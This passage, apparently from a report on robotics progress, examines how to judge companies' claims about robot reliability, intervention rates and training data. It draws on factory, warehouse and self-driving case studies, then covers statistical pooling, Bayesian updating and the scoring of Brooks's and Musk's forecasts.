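where b is the share of time the operator is busy. For two-minute rescues, the wait is 1 minute if the operator is busy half the time and 4 minutes at 80%. (The formula slightly overstates the wait for a small group, since a robot that has already stopped can't call again.) A company that can't afford long stops needs either more operators or more reliable robots.

In late 2023, the self-driving company Cruise said that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. At those rates, an assistant would be busy between 30% and 80% of the time, so the two claims are consistent.

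The limit holds only if the advertised ratio describes current staffing rather than a plan, and if the operator handles every failure. Workers at the site may also be clearing jams, and some failures go unnoticed, such as when a robot puts the wrong item in a box. Assigning one operator to every robot doesn't prove that the robots are unreliable, because the company may just be cautious in the first weeks at a new site.

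### Laundry and packing

DYNA Robotics' robots were already folding towels for commercial customers by early 2026. 董 reports that Yecheng Ma, DYNA's chief scientist, told the Shanghai forum that a robot had folded more than 800 napkins in 24 hours with no human intervention, or about one napkin every 108 seconds. By the rule of three, 24 hours without an intervention is compatible with a true rate of up to one intervention every eight hours, so the result doesn't prove that a laundry could leave the robot alone for every shift.

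More detailed figures come from two companies that run Physical Intelligence's models on their own robots. In February, Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by Weave, which folds laundry at a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra, which packs online orders. Weave counts interventions per full load of laundry, a unit that customers can understand. Weave found that adding its own recordings to the model's broad training halved interventions and cut repeated missed grasps by 42%.

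Ultra showed a continuous video of a full shift in which its robot was autonomous 96.4% of the time. The remaining 3.6% is about 2 minutes an hour, so one operator could in theory cover 27 such robots. At the 92% reported for Weave's laundry robot, the maximum would be 12. Ultra probably chose a good shift to film, and both companies benefit from making the technology look effective. Still, they disclosed that remote staff step in, which many robot videos leave out. Ultra's staff correct the robot's mistakes across thousands of orders, so we can't tell from the number of orders shipped how often the model succeeds unaided.

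### Figure at BMW

Figure's work at BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, shows why the customer's account matters. In February 2025 Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, claimed that a "fleet" of its robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that a single robot was practicing outside production hours. In about March the robot started loading parts during live production, still with only one robot working at a time. BMW Group had previously announced a "successful test" of the same model, so an announcement of that kind does not establish that a robot is doing production work.

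The F.02 robot picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them on a fixture for welding. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reported more than 1,250 hours of operation, more than 90,000 parts loaded and a contribution to more than 30,000 cars after 11 months. BMW has since confirmed the number of cars. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that the pilot involved two robots.

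Figure describes ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, so 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or about six months for one robot. Each loading cycle used three parts, so the robot completed about 30,000 cycles, an average of one every 150 seconds. BMW's process required a cycle of 84 seconds. At that pace, 30,000 cycles would take 700 hours, which leaves about 550 hours unexplained. The robot may have been waiting for the production line, or people may have been fixing it. Figure could settle this by publishing its count of interventions.

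Figure published its goals of no interventions and more than 99% of cycles correct in each shift, but it didn't report how often it met them. BGR's *Humanoid AI Robot Retired After Working On Over 30,000 BMW X3 Cars* nevertheless presents 99% accuracy as a result. An observer who finds an impressive number in a news story should check whether the company gave it as a target.

BMW then invited Figure back, which is a better sign than any of the first pilot's totals. Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* describes a 2026 project in which Figure 03 sorts parts into trolleys in the order that assembly workers need them. It isn't clear whether this is a repeat purchase, because the companies haven't disclosed what BMW pays, if anything. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* calls the work a "first demonstration". The investment research company Sacra reports that the plant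 has 40 Figure 03 robots but cites no source, and BMW's announcement gives no number.

### Amazon's Vulcan

Amazon developed the Vulcan robot for its own warehouses, where it picks items from fabric shelves and stows new ones. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes the stowing system, which has put away more than 500,000 items in a working warehouse. The paper analyzes 100,000 recent attempts, including the important kinds of error. Few robot companies publish anything similar about their deployments.

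Half a million stowed items is a small total. Hudson and colleagues designed each robot to stow 300 items an hour for more than 20 hours a day, and at that rate a single robot would reach 500,000 in less than three months. Amazon's workers stow more than 14 billion items a year by hand, or 500,000 about every 19 minutes. The total shows that the system can work in a real warehouse, but not that it has replaced much labor.

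The robots also depend on people. One worker feeds three robots, checking each item for damage and removing unsuitable ones such as liquids. At the design rate, that worker would handle an item every 4 seconds. Amazon intended the system to stow only 80% of items, leaving the rest to people. A remote operator's workload would therefore be a poor measure of the labor the system needs.

Rivière and Denain put reliability in such warehouses above 99%, based on interviews with roboticists. They also note that Vulcan works in an area without people and calls for help when it can't handle an item. Vulcan is strong evidence that robots can do this job but weak evidence about robot foundation models, because Hudson and colleagues deliberately used several specialized machines instead of one general robot. These include a gripper with built-in conveyor belts and a separate arm that holds back the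 shelves' elastic bands.

### Mercedes-Benz and AgiBot's electronics line

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest robot model in November 2026. *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (Gasgoo, 2026) describes a trial of the model on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. Google DeepMind reported a success rate of 96%.

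The companies call the trial a proof of concept, which ranks below regular paid work. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind didn't disclose the number of trials, the task time or the line speed. If the 96% refers to single brackets rather than full containers, a container of 20 would be entirely correct only 44% of the time.

If the robot handled 120 brackets an hour with a 96% success rate, it would fail on about five of them. At 2 minutes per rescue, one fully occupied operator could look after six robots. This failure rate might be acceptable in a pilot, but a factory would probably want fewer interruptions.

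The trial provides some evidence of transfer from the laboratory to the factory. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) quotes Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, as saying that performance dropped only slightly on the real line after a few weeks of additional training. Cardenas gave no figure for the drop, and his company sells the robot.

AgiBot reports a much higher success rate from a Nanchang factory owned by the electronics manufacturer Longcheer. According to 董, its robots worked on a live-streamed production line for six days, more than ten hours a day, and completed nearly 65,000 operations with a success rate of 99.99%. That implies about six or seven failures in a large sample. The broadcast also made it harder for AgiBot to leave a bad day out of its results.

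But 65,000 operations in about 60 hours is one every 3.3 seconds, so either several robots shared the work or each operation was very short. An operation might be only a small part of assembling or testing a device. 董 cautions that the company reported the figures itself and that they come from a standardized process. The figures don't show that AgiBot's robots are more reliable than the Apollo 2 at Mercedes-Benz, because an operation and a sorted bracket may be very different units.

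| Deployment | Who reported the results | Strongest sign so far |
|---|---|---|
| DYNA, folding | DYNA | Commercial customers, and one day without interventions |
| Figure at BMW | Figure, with BMW confirming the number of cars | A second project at the same plant |
| Amazon's Vulcan | Amazon, as both developer and user | Sustained warehouse work, with a published analysis of errors |
| Google DeepMind at Mercedes-Benz | Google DeepMind | A proof of concept on two production lines |
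| AgiBot at Longcheer | AgiBot | A six-day live broadcast |

### California's disengagement reports

Every result in the table depends on what a company chose to publish. Self-driving car companies had less choice because regulators required them to report, and their experience shows which kinds of mandatory report help outsiders.

California required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report their miles driven and their disengagements each year. A disengagement meant that a car left autonomous mode because the technology failed or because the test driver had to take over for safety. Journalists published rankings based on miles per disengagement.

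In the reports for 2019, the Chinese company Baidu came out ahead of Waymo, Google's sister company, which had far more experience:

| Company | Miles in 2019 | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 108,300 | 6 | 18,050 | 8,300 to 49,000 |
| Waymo | 1,454,137 | 110 | 13,219 | 11,000 to 16,000 |

The intervals overlap, so chance alone could explain Baidu's lead. Baidu averaged only about 206 miles per disengagement the year before, and an 88-fold improvement in one year is hard to attribute to better technology alone. A change in routes or in what Baidu counted could have contributed.

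The reports had more serious problems than small numbers. Each company judged for itself whether a takeover had been necessary for safety, and their standards could differ. Companies also chose which roads to test on, and a mile in central San Francisco is harder than a mile on a quiet suburban street. A company looked worse if it told its drivers to take over early or tested unfinished software in difficult places. Both Waymo and Cruise publicly criticized using disengagements to compare companies.

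Tesla was mostly absent because it classified the system it sold to customers as driver assistance, which requires a person to supervise. The millions of miles customers drove with it therefore didn't count as autonomous testing.

### Federal crash reports

In 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver assistance system had been active within the previous 30 seconds. Crashes are a better measure than disengagements because counting them depends less on a company's judgment, and other drivers or the police often have their own records of them.

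The crash reports NHTSA collects don't include how many miles each company's cars drove, so crash counts can't be converted into crash rates. In NHTSA's first summary of driver-assistance crashes, 273 of 392 involved Teslas. Tesla had a very large number of cars using such systems, and those cars sent crash data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers often learned of a crash only when a customer complained. NHTSA warned against using the counts to compare manufacturers. In 2025 it also stopped requiring reports of some less serious crashes, so a later fall in reported crashes may not mean that cars became safer.

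Companies could ask NHTSA to withhold three details as confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Without the account, a reader often can't tell whether the automated car hit something or another driver hit it while it was stopped.

Waymo and Tesla made different choices about what to publish beyond the federal crash reports. Waymo publishes its driverless miles by city and a list of crashes that outsiders can match with those reports. In 2025 its researchers used 56.7 million driverless miles to estimate that its cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious or worse injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads. The estimate is Waymo's own, but outsiders can repeat much of the calculation and challenge the human benchmark.

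For the third quarter of 2024, Tesla reported one crash per 7.08 million miles with its Autopilot system in use, one per 1.29 million without it, and a US average of one per 670,000. These rates aren't comparable because drivers use Autopilot largely on highways, where crashes are less frequent per mile, and are supposed to intervene before a crash. Tesla published these rates without the numbers of miles and crashes behind them, so outsiders couldn't calculate a confidence interval or adjust for road type.

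Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, which began in 2025, was closer to Waymo's, but Tesla initially kept an employee in each car and had its accounts of crashes withheld from the public. In October 2025, Tesla told investors that the cars had driven more than 250,000 miles. At that mileage, one more crash raises the crash rate by up to four per million miles, and nobody outside Tesla knew how many crashes the employees had prevented.

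### Lessons for factories and homes

The most useful lesson from cars is that a count of interventions needs to come with the amount of work done in the same period. For a robot, that work could be measured in hours of operation or items handled. Figure's count of 90,000 parts at BMW would be far more informative if Figure also reported how many times a person had to pause or reset the robot.

Intervention rates are useful for tracking one robot at one site, as long as the company keeps the same definition of an intervention. They are a poor basis for ranking companies, for the same reasons that disengagements were. If customers chose robots by their intervention rates, developers would have an incentive to pick easy sites and to avoid intervening even when a robot needs help.

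Outcomes are harder for a developer to manipulate when someone else records them. Factories and warehouses already track damaged goods, misplaced parts and minutes of lost production, and they have the same figures for human workers. A customer could publish these figures without revealing how the robot works. Ando proposes that developers attach a standard card to their results, listing the length of the evaluation, the number and type of interventions, the setup effort and the fallback when the robot fails. They would mark anything they hadn't measured as "not measured", so readers wouldn't mistake a gap for a good result.

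US safety rules require employers to report a worker's death within 8 hours and an amputation or hospital admission within 24, whether or not a robot was involved. These reports could reveal dangerous robots, but they wouldn't cover a robot that drops every tenth part without hurting anyone.

Robots are harder to monitor in homes than on roads or in factories. When a robot breaks a plate or leaves the laundry half folded, there is usually no police report or production log, and no other company is involved. The developer may have the only complete record, especially if its own staff operate the robot remotely. Homes also differ so much that an average across them could hide poor performance in cluttered ones. Buyers would learn more from how many hours the robot worked in each home, how many minutes of remote help it received, and what share of customers kept paying for it after several months.

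## Combining the indicators and checking past estimates

Estimating a company's training data in several ways usually gives different answers. Pooling them gives one estimate with a range, and Bayes' rule can similarly combine evidence about what a robot can do. Both methods can make an observer overconfident, so it also helps to know how earlier estimates and forecasts turned out.

### Pooling estimates of training data

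Suppose a company has stopped publishing its data total. An observer estimates 400,000 accepted hours from its spending, 200,000 from its collection capacity and 700,000 by extrapolating from its earlier totals. The observer thinks the spending estimate could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, the capacity estimate by a factor of 2 and the extrapolation by a factor of 1.5. Each factor gives a range that should contain the true total 90% of the time.

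Estimates like these are easier to pool on a logarithmic scale because their errors multiply. Doubling the usable share in a capacity estimate doubles the answer. The range for spending runs from 133,000 to 1.2 million around 400,000, so each end is a factor of three from the middle, and the range is symmetric on a logarithmic scale but not on an ordinary one. The logarithmic scale also keeps the largest estimate from dominating the average. The ordinary average of 10,000 and 1 million hours is 505,000, which is 50 times the lower estimate and about half the higher one. The logarithmic average is 100,000, which differs from each by a factor of 10.

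An estimate x with error factor f gets the weight w = 1/(ln f)², so precise estimates count for more. The pooled estimate X and its error factor F are then

ln X = Σ(w × ln x) / Σw

ln F = 1 / √Σw

| Method | Estimate in hours | Error factor | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 400,000 | 3 | 0.83 | 9% |
| Capacity | 200,000 | 2 | 2.08 | 23% |
| Extrapolation | 700,000 | 1.5 | 6.08 | 68% |
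| Pooled | About 500,000 | 1.4 | 8.99 | 100% |

The pooled range runs from about 360,000 to 700,000 hours. It is narrower than any of the three original ranges because independent errors partly cancel out.

The observer should still look into the disagreement before publishing that range. The two estimates don't overlap, since the capacity range ends at 400,000 hours and the extrapolation range starts at about 470,000. If both ranges reflected the true uncertainty and their errors were independent, the estimates would differ this much only about 1% of the time. The capacity estimate may have missed recordings the company bought, or the company may have switched from counting accepted hours to counting raw ones. If the observer can't find the reason, they can do what physicists often do and widen the pooled range until the estimates differ by no more than chance would normally produce. Here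 that gives a factor of about 1.8, or 270,000 to 920,000 hours.

A firm limit should restrict the range of estimates. If the company had announced 450,000 hours a year earlier and kept its recordings, the range should exclude lower totals. Averaging that figure in as a fourth estimate would wrongly lower the result.

### When the estimates share a source

The pooled range is also too narrow if the spending, the number of robots and the earlier totals all came from one press release. If the company exaggerated every figure in it by a factor of 2, all three estimates would double, and they would pool to 500,000 hours when the truth was 250,000. The estimates would still agree with each other as closely as before, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

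A simple remedy is to leave the shared error out of the pooling and add it afterwards. If the press release could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the total error is

ln F = √((ln 1.4)² + (ln 1.5)²)

which gives a factor of about 1.7, or a range from 290,000 to 840,000 hours. Further estimates from the same press release would shrink the first term but not the second, so even 100 of them couldn't bring the factor below 1.5.

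The estimates for Figure's Index aren't independent, because Figure supplied both the upload rates and the payment total. Their agreement mostly shows that Figure's announcements are consistent with each other. Pay records from a few dozen contributors would improve the estimate more than another number from Figure. Similarly, ten news articles that repeat one announcement count as one source.

### Weighing evidence about capability

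For capability, the observer can start with a rough belief and update it with Bayes' rule:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the robot is reliable / chance of the evidence if it is weak)

Suppose a reliable robot completes 90% of chores and a weak one completes 50%. The observer gives a new robot a 20% chance of being reliable, or odds of 0.25. The company then publishes an uncut video of the robot completing five chores in a row.

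A weak robot succeeds five times in a row on only 3% of attempts. But if the company filmed ten attempts and published the best, a weak robot would have a 27% chance of producing at least one perfect run, while a reliable robot would be almost certain to. A reliable robot is therefore 3.7 times as likely to produce this evidence. The odds that the robot is reliable rise to 0.92, which raises the observer's probability from 20% to 48%.

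Now suppose an outside tester picks the five chores, runs the robot once and publishes the result whatever happens. If the robot completes all five, the observer's belief rises from 20% to 83%. The robot has done the same thing as in the video, but a weak robot would have been much less likely to do it in this test.

| Evidence | Chance if reliable | Chance if weak | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
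| Uncut video, best of 50 attempts | Almost 100% | 80% | 24% |
| Uncut video, best of 10 attempts | Almost 100% | 27% | 48% |
| Outside test, all five chores completed | 59% | 3% | 83% |
| Outside test, at least one failure | 41% | 97% | 10% |

The video's value as evidence depends mostly on the number of attempts, which the observer has to guess. The outside test doesn't require that guess. It can also lower the observer's belief that the robot is reliable, whereas a company rarely publishes a video of its robot failing. A real robot could be anywhere between reliable and weak, so the exact percentages matter less than the difference between the two kinds of evidence.

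An observer can multiply the ratios for several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent. A second video from the same kitchen on the same day adds little to the first. For more independent evidence, It Can Think suggests watching which methods other researchers build on when they run experiments on common robots. Researchers have little reason to keep using a model that fails on their own robots, but this evidence is available only for models they can download.

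### How Epoch AI estimates undisclosed computation

Epoch AI faces a similar problem with language models, because many developers don't say how much computation they used for training. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three methods:

- **Hardware.** Multiply the number of chips, the training time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice, typically 30% to 50%. OpenAI reported about 2,500 chip-days for its image model ImageGPT, which comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ operations at a 30% share.
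- **Counting operations.** Multiply the number of parameters by the number of training examples, the number of passes through the data and 6.
- **Benchmark scores.** Find how much computation other models needed to reach similar scores.

Epoch AI grades each estimate by its 90% range. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. Missing details lower the grade. The estimate for MedBERT, a medical model, is "Likely" because its developers didn't state the number format, which could change the estimate by a factor of 4. The GPT-4 estimate is "Speculative" because it relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time.

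On this scale, the estimate of 700,000 hours for Generalist in August would be "Confident", and so would the raw hours for Index if the upload rates are roughly right. The accepted hours for Index would be "Likely" at best, because Figure hasn't said what share of the raw hours it accepts.

To avoid circular reasoning, Epoch AI also advises researchers who study whether computation improves benchmark scores to leave out estimates of computation made from those scores. Likewise, an observer who guesses the size of a dataset from a robot's performance can't then use that guess as evidence that more data makes better robots.

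Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) compares two methods of estimating OpenAI's computing capacity, measured in units of one Nvidia H100 chip. One method uses OpenAI's disclosure of how much electrical power its computers used, and the other uses news reports of how much it spent on renting them.

| Date | Estimate from power | Estimate from spending |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000 to 485,000) | 506,000 (297,000 to 773,000) |
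| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14 to 2.41 million) |

The estimates from power and spending are 6% apart for 2025 but differ by about a third for 2024. Epoch AI uses the power estimate instead of pooling the two, because OpenAI disclosed its power directly and the spending method needs more assumptions. Pooling would make little difference, giving about 410,000 for 2024.

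Epoch AI gets its ranges by drawing a random value for each uncertain input, calculating the result and repeating this many times. This method can also account for doubts about what a figure includes. OpenAI's power figures probably cover only computing equipment, but Epoch AI allows a 10% chance that they also include cooling and other overheads. An observer of robotics could similarly allow, say, a 30% chance that a data total counts raw hours. When two inputs are likely to share an error, such as one outlet's reports of Anthropic's spending in two years, Epoch AI gives them a correlation of 0.5. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) acknowledges that some of the ranges still involve guesswork.

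The estimate for Anthropic is a warning that indicators can disagree. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's power capacity at about 75% of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, but Anthropic's reported spending for the year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference. Because the memo came from a rival, Epoch AI gave the memo's figure for Anthropic a wider margin of error than OpenAI's figure for itself.

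Agreement between two estimates is weaker evidence than agreement with a later disclosure. Epoch AI checks its method for estimating model size on the original Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Adding up the parameters in each layer gives about 210 million, and the developers reported 213 million. The operation-counting formula passes a similar check on Meta's Llama 3.1. Using the 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens that Meta disclosed, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the same as Meta's figure. But because the developers had published the inputs, these checks mainly test the arithmetic and can't show whether the "Speculative" ranges are wide enough.

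Robotics has had at least two rougher checks. Generalist's weekly collection rate nearly predicted its next data total, while Figure's advertised production rate predicted about twice as many robots as the company later said it had made. Both checks compared a company's claims with its own later claims, so neither would have revealed consistent exaggeration.

### Scoring past forecasts

Estimates of current data are hard to check, but anyone can score a dated forecast once its date arrives. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that created the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and Elon Musk, whose company Tesla makes the Optimus humanoid, both have long public records of forecasts.

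| Forecast or target | Made in | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks: no robot that gives the elderly several kinds of physical help before 2028 | 2018 | Very likely to be right |
| Brooks: no deployed robot that carries parcels from a vehicle into a house before 2028 | 2018 | Likely to be right |
| Brooks: dexterous robot hands generally available between 2030 and 2040 | 2018 | Too early to score |
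| Musk: Optimus working in Tesla's factories by the end of 2024 | April 2024 | Missed, unless a few simple tasks count |
| Musk: several thousand Optimus robots doing useful things by the end of 2025 | January 2025 | Missed |
| Tesla: 50,000 Optimus robots in 2026 | 2025 or earlier | Almost certain to be missed |
| Musk: mass production of Optimus starting by the end of 2026 | October 2025 | Started, at a low rate |

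Brooks published his forecasts on January 1, 2018, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he concludes that they held up well but were slightly too optimistic overall. By mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he felt sure enough to score the forecasts about elderly care and parcels 18 months early. He had seen no convincing demonstration of either.

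This record is less impressive than it looks, because most of the forecasts say only that something won't happen before a certain year. Anyone who expects slow progress can be right by choosing a distant date, and the forecast stays right if the thing never happens. A forecast that something will happen by a given year is easier to get wrong. Brooks made both kinds about suborbital tourism. He predicted that flights more often than once a week would start no earlier than 2022 and no later than 2026. He was right about the earliest date but too optimistic about the latest. Of his forecasts about physical robots, only the one on hands includes a latest date.

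Brooks also judges his own forecasts. At the start of 2025 he added a category, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that resemble what people promised but depend on hidden human help. He puts Waymo's taxis there because remote staff can give the cars instructions. The distinction matters for robots because their operators may also be out of sight. But a forecaster who adds a category after making a prediction can use it to avoid admitting a mistake. It would be better to state in the original forecast how much remote help is allowed.

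Some of Brooks's skepticism about humanoids also looks mistaken now. In January he wrote that they had not demonstrated any practical work, although Figure's robots had already loaded parts at BMW for months. In July he dismissed the homes in humanoid demonstrations as movie sets. Two months later Figure reported its test in 30 unfamiliar homes. The test shows that developers no longer rely only on their own sets, but it doesn't refute his forecast, which is about a robot that can get around almost any US home, including its steps and clutter.

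### Tesla's targets for Optimus

Musk's errors have been larger and nearly all in the same direction. In April 2024 he expected deliveries to other companies to begin in 2025, but by July the date had moved to 2026 (Morris, 2024). *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the date was around the end of 2027. It had slipped by two to three years in two and a half years, so deliveries were about as far away in October 2026 as in April 2024. The slippage may have slowed, since earlier in 2026 Musk was already talking about sales by the end of 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Turns to Humanoid Robots After EV Sales Slump 9%*.

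Tesla missed its production targets by even more. Musk said in January 2025 that Tesla's internal plan was to build roughly 10,000 robots that year, and the target later fell to 5,000 and then 2,000. Quartz's *Tesla's big bet on humanoid robots may be hitting a wall* (2025) reports that Tesla had built only a few hundred after nearly eight months. At that pace it would have finished the year with fewer than 1,000, less than a tenth of the January target.

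How many of those robots did useful work depends on how "useful work" is defined. Tesla claimed in June 2024 that two Optimus robots were performing factory tasks autonomously. Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026) quotes Musk as saying in January 2026 that Optimus had done "some basic tasks" but was not in material use in the factories. A target such as "working in our factories" can't be scored fairly unless it states how many robots will work, for how long and on what jobs.

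Tesla once aimed to make 50,000 robots in 2026, according to *Tesla's Elon Musk Scales Down Optimus Production Plan and Robotaxi Expansion Target* (Sun, 2025). Musk later declined to give any target for the year. Electrek (2026) quotes him explaining that Optimus has more than 10,000 unique parts and that production can move only as fast as the slowest one. By September Tesla was making several hundred robots a week, according to *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* describes this as roughly a tenfold increase in recent months. Even if Tesla made 1,000 a week from then until the end of December, it would add only about 14,000 robots.

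Tesla has begun production on a line designed for a million robots a year, but EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) reports that Tesla's October update gave no output target. Lambert reports that Musk expects the line to take at least a year to reach its full rate of about 20,000 a week. That is roughly 40 times the September rate, if "several hundred" means about 500 a week.

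Tesla's record with cars was better. Musk wanted to build 5,000 Model 3s a week by December 2017, and Tesla reached that rate the following summer, according to Fortune (2026). That delay of about half a year is a poor guide to delays on a humanoid, because Tesla already knew how to make a car that customers could use.

Pooled estimates therefore shouldn't treat company targets as equally likely to be too high or too low. A production target is better treated as an upper limit, and a delivery date as the earliest plausible date. The same applies to planned data collection. Tesla intends to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practice tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy. Ten thousand robots working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would produce 20 million robot hours annually, far more than any published robot dataset. An observer shouldn't count any of those hours until Tesla shows that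 the robots are practicing.

### Current forecasts for robots

Brooks and Musk still disagree about the next ten years, though less than it seems. Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in real use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, but he allows that it may improve markedly. He also expects walking humanoids to stay too dangerous for people to be near unless someone invents new mechanical designs. Musk expects to solve Optimus's main AI, mechanical design and reliability problems around the end of 2027, then deliver robots for dangerous or repetitive industrial jobs. Both could be right if a factory robot can be useful with hands much worse than a person's.

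They also agree that hands are a central problem. Musk told investors that robot fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects but survive constant wear. This admission is stronger evidence than his delivery date. An optimistic chief executive would announce an ambitious date whether or not the robot was nearly ready, but has little reason to invent a weakness. The company leaders who told The Wall Street Journal in December 2025 that humanoids were overhyped deserve some weight for the same reason. One was Kaan Dogrusoz, chief executive of Weave, which had a laundry robot working in San Francisco within weeks of the article.

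Brooks has a commercial interest, since his company Robust AI sells warehouse robots that customers can steer by a handlebar. His forecast also lacks a probability and a test for "pathetic". A version others could score might be that, by January 1, 2036, no robot on sale will be able to pick up five different coins one at a time, hold them all in one hand and put them into a slot as fast as an average adult.

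The most optimistic forecasts are implausible when compared with production capacity. Brooks cites the head of a humanoid company who expects robots in 10% of US households by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots. Tesla's new line would need 13 years at full capacity to make that many. For deliveries of Optimus to outside companies, a reasonable range is from late 2027 to the end of 2029. Musk's date belongs at the early end of that range because all his previous dates were too early. But production has grown recently, so a delay of many more years is less likely than it was in 2025.

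### A template for a published estimate

An estimate is easier to check later if the analyst states exactly what it covers and what would change it. The examples below use the same format for a dataset and for a robot's ability.

| Field | Data estimate | Capability estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Generalist had about 700,000 hours of training data when it introduced GEN-1.5 | Helix 2.5 would complete about half of its attempts at three chores in homes it has never entered |
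| Date | Situation in August 2026, estimated in December 2026 | Model of September 2026, estimated in December 2026 |
| Unit | Hours of human-captured data, as Generalist counts them | Share of attempts with every step finished and no human help, averaged over towels, toys and beds |
| 90% range | 500,000 to 1.1 million | 35% to 65% |
| Sources | Two totals and one weekly collection rate, all from Generalist, so they count as one source | One test by Figure, with 420 trials in 30 homes |
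| What would change it | A new total, a different way of counting hours, or evidence that Generalist bought or discarded a large dataset | A test in homes that Figure did not choose, or evidence that Figure left out some trials |

The range for Helix 2.5 extends further below Figure's 56% than above it because Figure chose the homes and chores. A forecast also needs to state when someone will score it and what evidence they will use.

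Observers should also keep their old estimates and compare them with later disclosures. If companies reveal 20 of the numbers that an observer estimated, about 18 should fall inside the observer's 90% ranges. If only 12 do, the observer has been too confident and should use wider ranges.
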